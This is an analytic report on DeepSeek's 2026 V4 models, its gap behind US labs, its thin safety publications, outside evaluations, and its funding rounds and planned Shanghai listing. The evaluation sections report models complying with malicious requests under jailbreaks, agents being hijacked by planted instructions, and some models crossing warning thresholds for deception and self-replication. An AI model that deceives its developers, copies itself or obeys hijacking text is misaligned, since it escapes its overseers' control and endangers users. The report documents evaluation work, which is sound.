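### How far behind the frontier

DeepSeek's engineers estimated that V4-Pro was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, estimated an overall gap of about 8 months in the *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, while it scored close to much newer models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

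CAISI used a statistical model in which each AI model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). It estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

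| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which tests are used. V4-Pro was close to the American models in science and mathematics, but far behind on the software and reasoning tests, whose tasks were not public. CAISI built two of the tests on which V4-Pro did worst, and it estimated the model's cybersecurity score from only a sample of the tasks. But CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and developers can't easily tune a model to tasks they haven't seen. In the leaked investor minutes, Liang himself put the gap at 12 to 18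 months, longer than CAISI's estimate.

V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, more than R1 did. It was still cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

### A faster summer

DeepSeek sped up its releases in the summer of 2026. It made seven in the 45 weeks from R1 to V3.2, and then five in the 11 weeks from July 31 to October 17.

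*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the first of the five raised V4-Flash from 40 to 50 points on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That put it above V4-Pro (44) but behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 (57), which had become the leading open-weight model.

On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new design. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Its cache uses a quarter as much of the chips' fast memory as the previous generation's. In a VentureBeat report on the launch, Franzen (2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, about a twelfth and a sixth of V4-Pro's launch prices. He found that early outside evidence supported DeepSeek's claim that the model is good value better than any claim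 that it leads in intelligence. Osawa writes in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that the October update brought the model closer to the frontier.

DeepSeek thought well enough of V4.1-Flash to begin phasing out V4-Pro. From September 14, 32 days after V4-Pro's full release, it planned to send all requests for that model to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. On November 8 the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported that V4.1-Pro was in limited testing, citing a rise in a developer's score for "V4 Pro" from 24 to 32 tasks out of 50. But if DeepSeek was still redirecting requests, the developer may have been testing V4.1-Flash.

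This burst looks more like racing than anything DeepSeek did in 2025. It could also have come from new chips and a new design, which would speed up a lab regardless of what its rivals were doing. Liang reportedly told investors in July that most of DeepSeek's computing power had arrived in the previous two months.

### What DeepSeek published about safety

DeepSeek's papers explain in great detail how it made its models cheap, but cover safety much more briefly. The first R1 paper, in January 2025, described a final round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness but reported no dedicated safety tests. The Nature version, published eight months later, included such tests, after reviewers' comments led the researchers to add more about safety.

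Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its own models' safety risks. The researchers tested R1 and V3 and found that open models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, a summary of the safety material, lists six standard benchmarks and an in-house test covering 28 categories of risk. R1 was comparable to leading models on the standard benchmarks but had weaknesses on intellectual property.

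DeepSeek's own service also screens conversations, first with a list of keywords and then with a model that reviews them for risk. The researchers rated R1 as moderately safe by itself and safer with this screening. People who download R1 get only the model, so they have to build their own screening or do without.

The published tests mostly measured whether a model gives harmful or discriminatory answers. They provided little information about severe risks, such as a model deceiving its developers or copying itself to other computers.

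DeepSeek didn't build on this start when it released V4. The technical report has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) lists V4's license, intended uses and data sources, and describes how it tries to remove personal information from training text, but it lists no safety tests.

### Promises and private tests

In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to Longterm Wiki, they promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models and to be open about what their most advanced models can and can't do. The wording resembled that of the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had announced that May. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Seoul Commitments encouraged companies to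 identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed one. DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul Commitments, though the Chinese start-up Zhipu did.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that specify which capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards. DeepSeek has no publicly known equivalent. Without one, outsiders can't tell which test results would make the lab delay a model, or whether any would.

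DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. The South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the lab had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks, but DIGITIMES notes that the scope and timing are unknown and that DeepSeek didn't comment. In the same article, Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance nonprofit in Singapore, says American labs publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. Other experts say Chinese companies keep theirs quiet because the authorities are watchful and bad news could damage confidence in the market.

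Chinese law also requires companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the authorities. Those checks focus on content, including political content, so passing them is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

DeepSeek could plausibly have tested V4 for severe risks and kept the results secret, but this explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek than for most companies. The lab normally publishes its designs, its training methods and even its failed fixes, and it had already reported R1's weaknesses in Nature without obvious harm to itself.

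### What outsiders found

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but that it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

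CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. The American rate must have been about 8 percent or lower, since no rate can exceed 100 percent.

The agency had a political reason to find fault. President Trump had ordered the work in his AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary presented the results as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI." CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is fair to measure but doesn't test whether a model is dangerous. Its choice of American rivals also affected the comparison, since GPT-5 was more than two months newer than R1-0528.

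Still, bias is unlikely to explain a gap between 94 and 8 percent. The American models included gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so openness doesn't obviously explain it either. CAISI also doesn't seem to have decided its conclusions in advance, since it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model in 2025 but reported in 2026 that V4-Pro was usually cheaper. The 2026 evaluation covered only capability and cost, however, so it doesn't show whether V4 was harder to misuse than R1.

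A Chinese study provides some check on national bias. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested about 20 Chinese and foreign models, including DeepSeek's, for severe risks. In each area it set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models crossed it for persuasion. For most models, the researchers couldn't rule out that they had also crossed it in biology and chemistry.

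AI45Lab, the project's website, describes scales for how severe and how likely each harm would be, and recommends repeating the tests as models change. The laboratory set its own risk thresholds, and a Chinese state institute might hesitate to call a favored Chinese model dangerous. But it put most models in similar risk zones regardless of country. Its results are also compatible with CAISI's, since a weak model can be easy to misuse but not very dangerous. CAISI measured how easily a model can be misused, while the Shanghai study mostly measured how much harm it could do.

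The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades companies rather than models in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts use public documents and a questionnaire to score each company on about 35 indicators in six areas. DeepSeek got an F in July 2025 (0.37 out of 4.3) and a D that December (1.02). Anthropic had the highest overall grade both times, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI.

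This method rewards publication, so a company that tests in private does badly. It may also give too little credit for duties under Chinese law. The institute isn't neutral about the industry. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Anyone can check that DeepSeek has published very little on how it would handle a dangerous model, so these objections weaken that finding less than they weaken the comparison with American labs.

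### A warning at Wuzhen

Liang rarely speaks in public, so in November 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli (Victor Chen in Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*), represented the lab at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He expected a "honeymoon phase" of three to five years in which AI mostly helps people work. In five to ten years, it would start to replace some jobs, and technology companies should warn people which ones. In ten to twenty years, it might replace most jobs and severely disrupt society, and companies would have to act as "guardians of humanity."

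Chen then raised the question himself: "Can we slow down or stop development? Not really." He explained that some company would always push ahead. He added that to make exceptional profits from AI, a company must capture the value created by replacing human workers.

Chen's remarks are the closest anyone at DeepSeek has come in public to describing a coordination trap. He thought the danger was real and that restraint by some companies wouldn't stop the others. But he didn't say that DeepSeek would prefer a general slowdown, and he went on to call himself an optimist about technology. Someone who believes that stopping is impossible can treat that as a reason to seek an agreement or as an excuse not to, and Chen didn't propose one.

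In July 2026, Liang met privately with investors for four hours. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, the dangers of AGI never came up. ChinaTalk also thought Liang didn't sound like someone racing against time, and he said his researchers rarely worked overtime.

Liang's silence about the danger doesn't prove that he is unconcerned, since investors usually ask about revenue and nobody has confirmed the minutes. Chen had been asked how AI could benefit society, which invited broader thoughts. But a founder who felt trapped in a dangerous race might be expected to mention it to the people he was asking to fund it. If Liang doesn't think the danger is serious, he isn't in a coordination trap, whatever Chen believes.

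### Open weights and missed checks

A weak safety check matters more when a lab publishes its weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, fix faults or switch it off. DeepSeek switched off V4-Flash on its API in September 2026, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. The whole model is 160 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). The MIT license also lets people retrain the model, which can weaken any safeguards DeepSeek trained into it.

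A lab that releases weights has more reason to test before release than one that only hosts its model, because people can keep using downloaded copies after the lab finds a flaw. If a flaw causes the same amount of harm every month, it does 24 times as much harm in copies used for two years as in a hosted model fixed after one month. This also applies to V4, which DeepSeek called a "preview," because the label doesn't make the release any easier to take back.

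There is also a good case that openness improves safety. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission or help. CAISI ran V4-Pro on cloud chips and published its results a week after the release. Researchers can also study how an open model works inside and test new safeguards, which is much harder with a model available only through an API. At Wuzhen, the game developer Feng Ji made a more political argument. He worried that AI would concentrate power in a few companies, and said DeepSeek's cheap, open models had made him more optimistic.

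Outside testing can't make up for a missed check before release, though, because the results come too late to keep the weights private. A model eight months behind the frontier still adds little danger if the leading models are harmless, or if people have had time to prepare for what they can do. It adds more if the leading labs are relying on access controls to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, because an open model with the same ability would arrive within a year, without those controls.

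### Haste or indifference

DeepSeek's public record fits indifference to safety testing better than it fits cutting tests to save time, the third mark of racing. The lab published no safety tests with R1, when it may have been hurrying to match OpenAI, and none with V4, after 16 months of work. If time had been the problem, V4 should have come with more testing than R1. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept them private, or it may never have thought them very important.

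A lab that skips safety tests out of indifference can do as much damage as one that skips them out of haste, but the remedy is different. An agreement to slow down would give a hurried lab time for the tests it wanted to run, while an indifferent lab might spend the extra months developing a more efficient attention mechanism. Getting the indifferent lab to test would take a rule requiring it, or customers who refused to use untested models.

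The releases from July to October 2026 are harder to judge. By then DeepSeek was releasing models quickly and faced strong competition from other open models, but nobody outside the lab knows how, or for how long, it tested them. Dated records of its internal evaluations would help show whether competition led it to test less, particularly if the tests got shorter as Moonshot and Zhipu pulled ahead.

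## Why DeepSeek took outside money in 2026

In early 2025 investors wanted a stake in DeepSeek, which had built R1, but Liang turned them away. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that he was in no hurry for money and feared outsiders would interfere in DeepSeek's decisions. He began talks with investors in April 2026. DeepSeek closed a first round of about 51 billion yuan in June and reportedly a second of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in October. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public in Shanghai.

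People who doubted that DeepSeek was after money could point to its lack of outside investors. DeepSeek took outside money in 2026, so Liang's reasons for changing his mind now matter to that argument.

### Mythos, staff and chips

Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that an American rival had prompted the change. In April Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model, which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in software. If those three people are right, a rival's progress changed how much DeepSeek planned to spend, which is close to the second mark of racing.

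The timing fits, since the talks with investors began the same month. But the sources are anonymous, and people close to a large deal may favor a dramatic account of it.

A garbled passage in the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors may support them. In the English version published by Momentum Works' newsletter, The Low Down, an investor asks about catching up to "the MILES/office level" in coding. Liang answers that the "office" target is fairly certain, while the "MIS" one is only a goal. Momentum Works explains the odd words as the name of DeepSeek's own training software, but it would be strange to speak of catching up with that. A machine transcribing speech could easily have turned Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, into "office" and "MIS." If so, Liang was telling investors in May that he expected to match Opus and hoped to match Mythos. This reading is a guess,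 but it makes much better sense of the exchange.

Liang gave a different reason for raising money: he wanted to keep his staff. DeepSeek pays its researchers partly in share options, the right to buy shares later at a set price. Options are hard to value until an outside investor has bought shares, which sets a price for them. A stock-market listing eventually lets people sell. ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers, according to a September report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Liang had said in 2024 that hard problems and open publication attracted the best people, but by 2026 these apparently weren't enough to keep all of them.

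The third reported cause is the cost of compute. Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* that surging computing costs forced DeepSeek to rethink its resistance to outside capital. The lab's spending supports this. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, against 1.2 billion in all of 2025. The total includes rented servers and purchased chips and other equipment.

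Stock options needed an outside price, but a round of one billion yuan would have set one just as well as a round of 51 billion. The need for compute explains the size of the round much better. Mythos could explain why Liang acted in April, but it probably isn't why DeepSeek started buying chips. He told investors on May 20 that most of DeepSeek's computing power had arrived in the previous two months, and DeepSeek must have ordered at least some of it before the Mythos preview came out.

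### More than a trading fund could earn

High-Flyer could easily afford DeepSeek's 2025 infrastructure, which cost 1.2 billion yuan. One outside estimate put the fund's revenue that year at a little over $700 million, or about 5 billion yuan, so the infrastructure cost was roughly a quarter of revenue. In the next seven months DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan, more than twice the fund's revenue for all of 2025, which was a very good year. At that level of revenue, High-Flyer would need ten years to bring in as much as the first funding round raised, and about 30 years to match the two rounds together.

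Liang also put 20 billion yuan of his own fortune into the first round. Infrastructure spending in early 2026 was running at about 19 billion yuan a year, so his money would have covered roughly a year of it. He could therefore have put off outside investors only a little longer if he meant to keep spending at that pace.

He seems to have planned to spend much more than 19 billion yuan a year, because at that rate the money from both rounds would last about eight years, far longer than AI labs usually plan for. Either DeepSeek wanted an enormous reserve or it expected its costs to multiply. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) points to rising costs. It describes computing power as the central priority of the second round and mentions a large data center that DeepSeek is building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It also cites an industry analyst who thought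 DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and who expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. Global Times is a state-run paper that tends to promote large national projects, but DeepSeek's spending had already grown much faster than the analyst expected models to grow.

More money wouldn't remove every obstacle. Liang told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data, which meant preparing and checking examples for the models to learn from. He first said that a lab with DeepSeek's capital couldn't afford as much high-quality labeling as American labs. Asked later whether the new money would help, he said that the problem had little to do with capital, because American labs had started earlier and DeepSeek could already pay to expand its labeling as fast as it could manage. He expected Chinese labs to handle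 the problem fairly well within a year.

### Money without votes

The amounts in the table come from 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026).

| Investor in the June round | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 |
| Tencent | about 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and a related fund | about 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | about 3 each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | about 1.5 each |
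| National AI Industry Investment Fund | about 0.98 |

DeepSeek was reportedly valued at 350 to 400 billion yuan, so the investors other than Liang together got 8 or 9 percent of the company for about 31 billion yuan.

The outside investors got very little power for their money. All of them except the state AI fund invested through a partnership that holds the DeepSeek shares. Its members benefit if the shares gain value but have no vote in the company. They also agreed to keep their stakes for five years, according to 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构*.

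The venture capitalists Liang met in 2023 were impatient, and these terms addressed that problem. By 2026, investors wanted a stake in DeepSeek so much that they agreed to wait and to let him decide what to do in the meantime.

Only the state AI fund bought its shares directly and received voting rights. Its stake was about a quarter of 1 percent, too small to outvote anybody. The exception may reflect how the government expects companies to treat a state investor more than it reflects who runs DeepSeek. Officials already had stronger means of influence, such as travel permits and the screening of investors.

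Even after June, therefore, DeepSeek badly fits the usual version of the profit explanation, in which impatient shareholders push a lab to hurry. The investors could refuse to fund another round, but they showed no sign of wanting to.

### What Liang told investors on May 20

Investors had committed the full amount of the first round by May 20, when Liang spoke to them online for four hours. The text of the meeting didn't circulate until July.

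The text is still unconfirmed. It is a machine transcript of an unofficial recording, and translators added further errors. One English version inflates sums in yuan tenfold, an easy mistake because Chinese uses units of 10,000 and 100 million for large numbers. Any version that has Liang contributing 200 billion yuan must be wrong, given the size of the round. The main arguments are more reliable than the exact wording because they recur through the meeting and mostly agree with what Liang had said in public.

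Liang presented restraint as a strategy. ChinaTalk reports that managers try to keep assigned work to at most half of an employee's time, and that researchers can spend the rest on whatever interests them if compute is available. Liang also refuses projects that don't serve the main goal. In 2025 the lab considered closing its neglected consumer products but kept them because their users were so loyal. He regarded hallucination (chatbots making things up) as a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but not prioritize.

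Exploratory research needs ideas more than chips. That suited DeepSeek, which had about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power and couldn't copy everything they did. He compared this kind of research to a lucky dip that anyone at the lab could try.

He also put **AGI before revenue**. DeepSeek would concentrate on a general agent, starting with coding, and leave specialized agents for finance or medicine until later. Once it had much better AI, useful products would be easy to make. When an investor asked how he would balance research against public shareholders, he said he wanted both. If technical progress ever stopped, he said, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling API access and still have enough business to support a listed company.

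As part of the plan, Liang wanted each model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek's own researchers, so that they could finish the next one sooner. He considered this the fastest route to AGI. He said AI was already very useful in this work, but only alongside people. He did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, though he thought progress might become "non-linear" as AI sped up AI research.

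He thought today's systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He believed that solving this would make general intelligence easy, but admitted that nobody, including DeepSeek, had yet found a method that worked.

If Liang is right that AI can speed up AI research, a lab that is behind can fall further behind. If two labs work at the same speed and one is a year behind, the gap stays at a year. But if the leader's newest model lets it work twice as fast, the leader makes two years' progress in the next year while the follower makes one. The follower is then two years of work behind at its own pace. A lab that believes this has a reason to spend heavily now, even if it has no interest in customers.

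Liang estimated that DeepSeek was a year or more behind the American leaders, and he wanted to cut the gap to three to six months. His view was gloomier than that of DeepSeek's engineers, who had claimed a three-to-six-month gap for V4 in their April technical report, though only in reasoning.

DeepSeek states its goal as a distance from its rivals, which a lab that ignored them wouldn't do. The goal also matters more than similar talk from 2023, when Liang wanted to replicate GPT-4 and had one fund to pay for it. ChinaTalk's impression that Liang wasn't racing against time may still be fair about his working hours and his patience with odd ideas.

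### Why give the models away?

Investors wondered how DeepSeek could make money from models that anyone can download. Liang expected no company to earn windfall profits from models, because there were too many competitors. He said time and cost separated these competitors, so a company that controlled its costs would earn a bit more.

This helps explain why DeepSeek releases its weights. If the profit comes from running a model cheaply, customers who can download the model may still prefer to pay the company that runs it best. Some of the businesses that adopted R1 apparently did so. Open releases also bring DeepSeek recognition and recruits, as Liang had said earlier.

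The argument works less well against companies that are equally good at running models. A large cloud company could run DeepSeek's weights on its own chips and charge less, without having paid for any of the research. DeepSeek makes this easier by also publishing much of its efficient software. Liang seems to accept the risk because he expects the technology to keep advancing, and DeepSeek hopes to be selling its next model by the time rivals have learned to run the current one cheaply. ChinaTalk thinks he assumes that future AI, including AGI, will be open and that China will drive down the price of using it, as it has with manufactured goods.

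While raising money, he told investors that very high margins would be abnormal and that companies would stop building their own models once they found the business wasn't so profitable.

### A server that pays for itself in ten months

DeepSeek's actual prices were less modest. According to the transcript, Liang's rule was to set API prices so that the hardware paid for itself in ten months. Assume that a server costs 1 million yuan and lasts five years:

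1. To repay its cost in ten months, it has to bring in 100,000 yuan a month.
2. Five years is 60 months, so it brings in 6 million yuan over its life, or six times its cost.
3. After subtracting the original million, DeepSeek has 5 million left to cover electricity, staff and everything else.

If hardware were the only cost, it would equal one sixth of revenue, and the gross margin would be 83.3 percent. This margin depends heavily on how long the server remains useful, as the table shows.

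| Time to repay the hardware | Three-year life: revenue as a multiple of cost | Gross margin | Five-year life: revenue as a multiple of cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7.2 | 86% | 12 | 92% |
| 10 months | 3.6 | 72% | 6 | 83% |
| 20 months | 1.8 | 44% | 3 | 67% |

The rule also assumes that a server earns as much in its fifth year as in its first, although AI prices usually fall and newer chips do more work. If its monthly earnings halved each year, it would bring in only about 2.3 times its cost over five years. It would still repay its cost in the first ten months, before its earnings fell, which is a good reason to want a quick payback.

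Two other figures give almost the same margin. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* drew on two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances, and Chinese reports of that story give the API's gross margin for January to July 2026 as 82.9 percent. DeepSeek also calculated a 545 percent "profit margin" for its service in February 2025, but it divided profit by cost instead of revenue. At that rate, 100 yuan of costs would produce 545 yuan of profit on 645 yuan of revenue, which is a gross margin of 84.5 percent.

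These margins may not include the same costs, so some of the agreement could be luck. But the 82.9 percent figure came from different sources than the transcript, so it makes the ten-month rule more believable. It also makes it harder to believe that DeepSeek was still charging only a small margin over its costs, as Liang said in 2024 that it did for V2.

The 545 percent was theoretical, however. DeepSeek calculated it, along with daily revenue of $562,027, by assuming that it charged R1's full price for every token it processed. ChinaTalk describes both figures as what R1's API earned on an average day, but DeepSeek's website and app were free, and it charged less for V3 and offered discounts at night. Revenue of $562,027 a day would come to about $205 million a year. DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025 was about $7 million, around 3 percent of that.

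### Revenue grows and prices rise

DeepSeek's business grew very quickly from almost nothing in 2026. The table combines revenue The Information reported with other figures from Chinese accounts, including 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026).

| Million yuan | All of 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 | about 475 |
| Net loss | 935 | 715 |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | about 1,200 | about 11,000 |

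DeepSeek's overall gross margin was 44.6 percent, far below the API's 82.9 percent. Free users probably account for most of the difference. If almost all the revenue came from the API, serving paying customers cost about 80 million yuan and other services about 180 million.

DeepSeek's net loss can be much smaller than its 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending because a company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it. If DeepSeek had spent all 11 billion yuan on equipment and spread the cost over five years, its expenses would rise by 2.2 billion yuan a year. Investors therefore can't learn much from the current loss about how the new hardware will affect the accounts. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) rightly warns that revenue and infrastructure spending are different measures, so comparing them doesn't show how large the loss is.

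Most of that hardware can't have been earning much yet. In mid-July The Information put DeepSeek's annualized revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, at $400 million to $500 million. Under the ten-month rule, earning that much requires hardware worth about ten times the monthly revenue, or 2.2 to 2.8 billion yuan. DeepSeek had spent four or five times as much by the end of July. Some of the difference may be equipment that hadn't arrived or was partly idle, but a large share was presumably for research and training.

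On August 17 DeepSeek raised its prices sharply and began charging more at busy times. These were the prices for V4-Flash, in yuan per million tokens.

| | Before August 17 | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| New input | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Output | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |

张 reports that DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's output price from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times. Both prices were still below the $15 Moonshot charged for Kimi K3 and the $25 Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.

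The price rise for V4-Pro looks smaller next to its April launch price of $3.48. DeepSeek had cut that price by three quarters before raising it, so the new peak price was only 14 percent above the launch price, and the off-peak price was 43 percent below it. V4-Flash is a clearer case of a lab charging what customers will pay. If DeepSeek's API already had a margin near 83 percent, doubling its average price without losing customers would pay back the cost of the hardware in five months instead of ten.

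DeepSeek may also have been short of chips. Charging more at busy times persuades some customers to wait until servers would otherwise be idle, which would be sensible even for a lab that didn't care about profit. But this doesn't explain why the off-peak prices for V4-Flash also rose.

The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the company's revenue growth to the price increase and the models' continued popularity, citing two people with direct knowledge. At $1 billion a year, DeepSeek would bring in about $83 million a month, more than its total from January to July. In May, Liang had mentioned the possibility of a few hundred million dollars in business revenue for 2026. If DeepSeek brought in $50 million to $83 million a month from August to December, its revenue for the year would be roughly $320 million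 to $490 million.

### The leak and the second round

DeepSeek began a second funding round in mid-July, a month after closing the first. It sought 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan.

After the transcript leaked, Liang was reportedly so angry that he paused the round and put off the listing, according to ChinaTalk. Pausing was a risky move for someone in a hurry, but the pause was short. DeepSeek had resumed the round by August 7, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported. The company could withstand a few weeks' delay because it had just received 51 billion yuan and investors were competing for the next shares.

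*China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes DeepSeek's second round as part of an effort to keep up with Western frontier companies, and reports that DeepSeek raised its target twice. New investors reportedly included a fund belonging to the city of Hefei and an investment firm linked to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Tencent, CATL and the state AI fund planned to invest again. On October 22 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed the round at $15 billion, nearly double the original goal (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026). Global Times wrote the same day that investors might still need a few days to finalize it.

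If DeepSeek kept the earlier valuation, the new investors paid 100 billion yuan for about a sixth of the company. Liang would still control it comfortably, but he had sold far more of it than in June.

### Preparing for Shanghai

In July DeepSeek was already talking to accountants and banks, and planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December. It expected to apply for a listing at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. By September it had chosen CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's section for technology companies. CITIC was examining DeepSeek's records, but the two companies had not yet signed the formal agreement that starts a Chinese company's pre-listing preparation.

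DeepSeek also planned to hire its first chief financial officer. Two people told Reuters that it had chosen Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture-capital firm GL Ventures who had invested in DeepSeek's rival MiniMax. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026), called the appointment a significant step from a research lab to a more conventional company.

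腾讯科技 reports that the lock-up for new investors might also fall from five years to three, to fit listing rules. It quotes an unnamed market insider who expected DeepSeek to be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, three to five times its latest valuation. 腾讯科技 belongs to Tencent, which had bought about 10 billion yuan of DeepSeek's shares, so that forecast may not be impartial.

By October, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected a listing early in 2027. In December 2026 the listing was still a plan, and technology shares had fallen, which could make it harder to sell the company's shares at a high price.

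### What remains of "no near-term commercial aims"

The phrase "hedge-fund-financed AI lab" described DeepSeek well until the end of 2025. That year its revenue covered about 4 percent of its infrastructure spending, and it had no outside shareholders who expected it to cover more.

That description no longer fits the company. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had to commercialize and might eventually support itself with revenue from business customers. Since then it has raised prices, looked for a finance chief and prepared to list its shares. In September it advertised 150 jobs in a team that builds the software around its agents, when the whole company had only about 300 employees. A lab with no interest in products wouldn't expand like that, although agents are also part of Liang's plan for faster research.

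The sale of shares and the plan for revenue give the profit explanation the kind of independent evidence it lacked before, but only for 2026. DeepSeek finished V3 and R1 long before anybody bought shares, so the listing is not evidence of why Liang built them.

Research still comes first in the budget. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent 23 times as much on infrastructure as it took in, and Liang has kept enough votes to continue. Many of his investors don't seem to want him to change course. 凤凰网 reports that some of them value model companies less by their current cash flow than by their chance of reaching AGI.

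Shareholders who are paying for a chance at AGI may be worse for caution than shareholders who want profit, because they have reason to want more powerful models sooner, as does Liang. Pressure for revenue can lead a lab to polish its products, which takes people away from work on those models. DeepSeek's own researchers may have the most immediate interest in the share price, since the first investors agreed to hold their stakes for five years and Liang wanted the staff's options to be worth something.

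## How commentators explain DeepSeek, and the objections

Most published explanations of DeepSeek date from the weeks after R1, when outsiders knew little about its finances and Liang had given only two long interviews about the lab. The share sales and leaked minutes of 2026 make it easier to judge which explanations were right.

### Restraint as a way to make money

In a July 2026 DoNews column, *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”*, 佘宗明 went through Liang's leaked remarks to investors. The column lists eight things DeepSeek refuses to do, including maximizing profit, closing its models and chasing users, and one thing it wants, AGI. It also quotes a remark that offers a business rationale for the refusals. Liang said that a company wanting 5 percent of the AI market's profit would lose to one that wanted only 1 percent, so the best strategy was to earn a reasonable profit and let restraint make the company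 competitive.

A skeptic can add that High-Flyer is a commercial fund and that Liang set up DeepSeek as an ordinary company under his own control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later capped what its early investors could earn. Liang did neither, so he would receive most of the gain if AGI turned out to be worth a fortune. Fan and Li report that his net worth rose from about $16.7 billion to $36 billion after the first funding round, which made him the richest founder of an AI model company. On this view, Liang released free models and kept prices low as a long-term investment.

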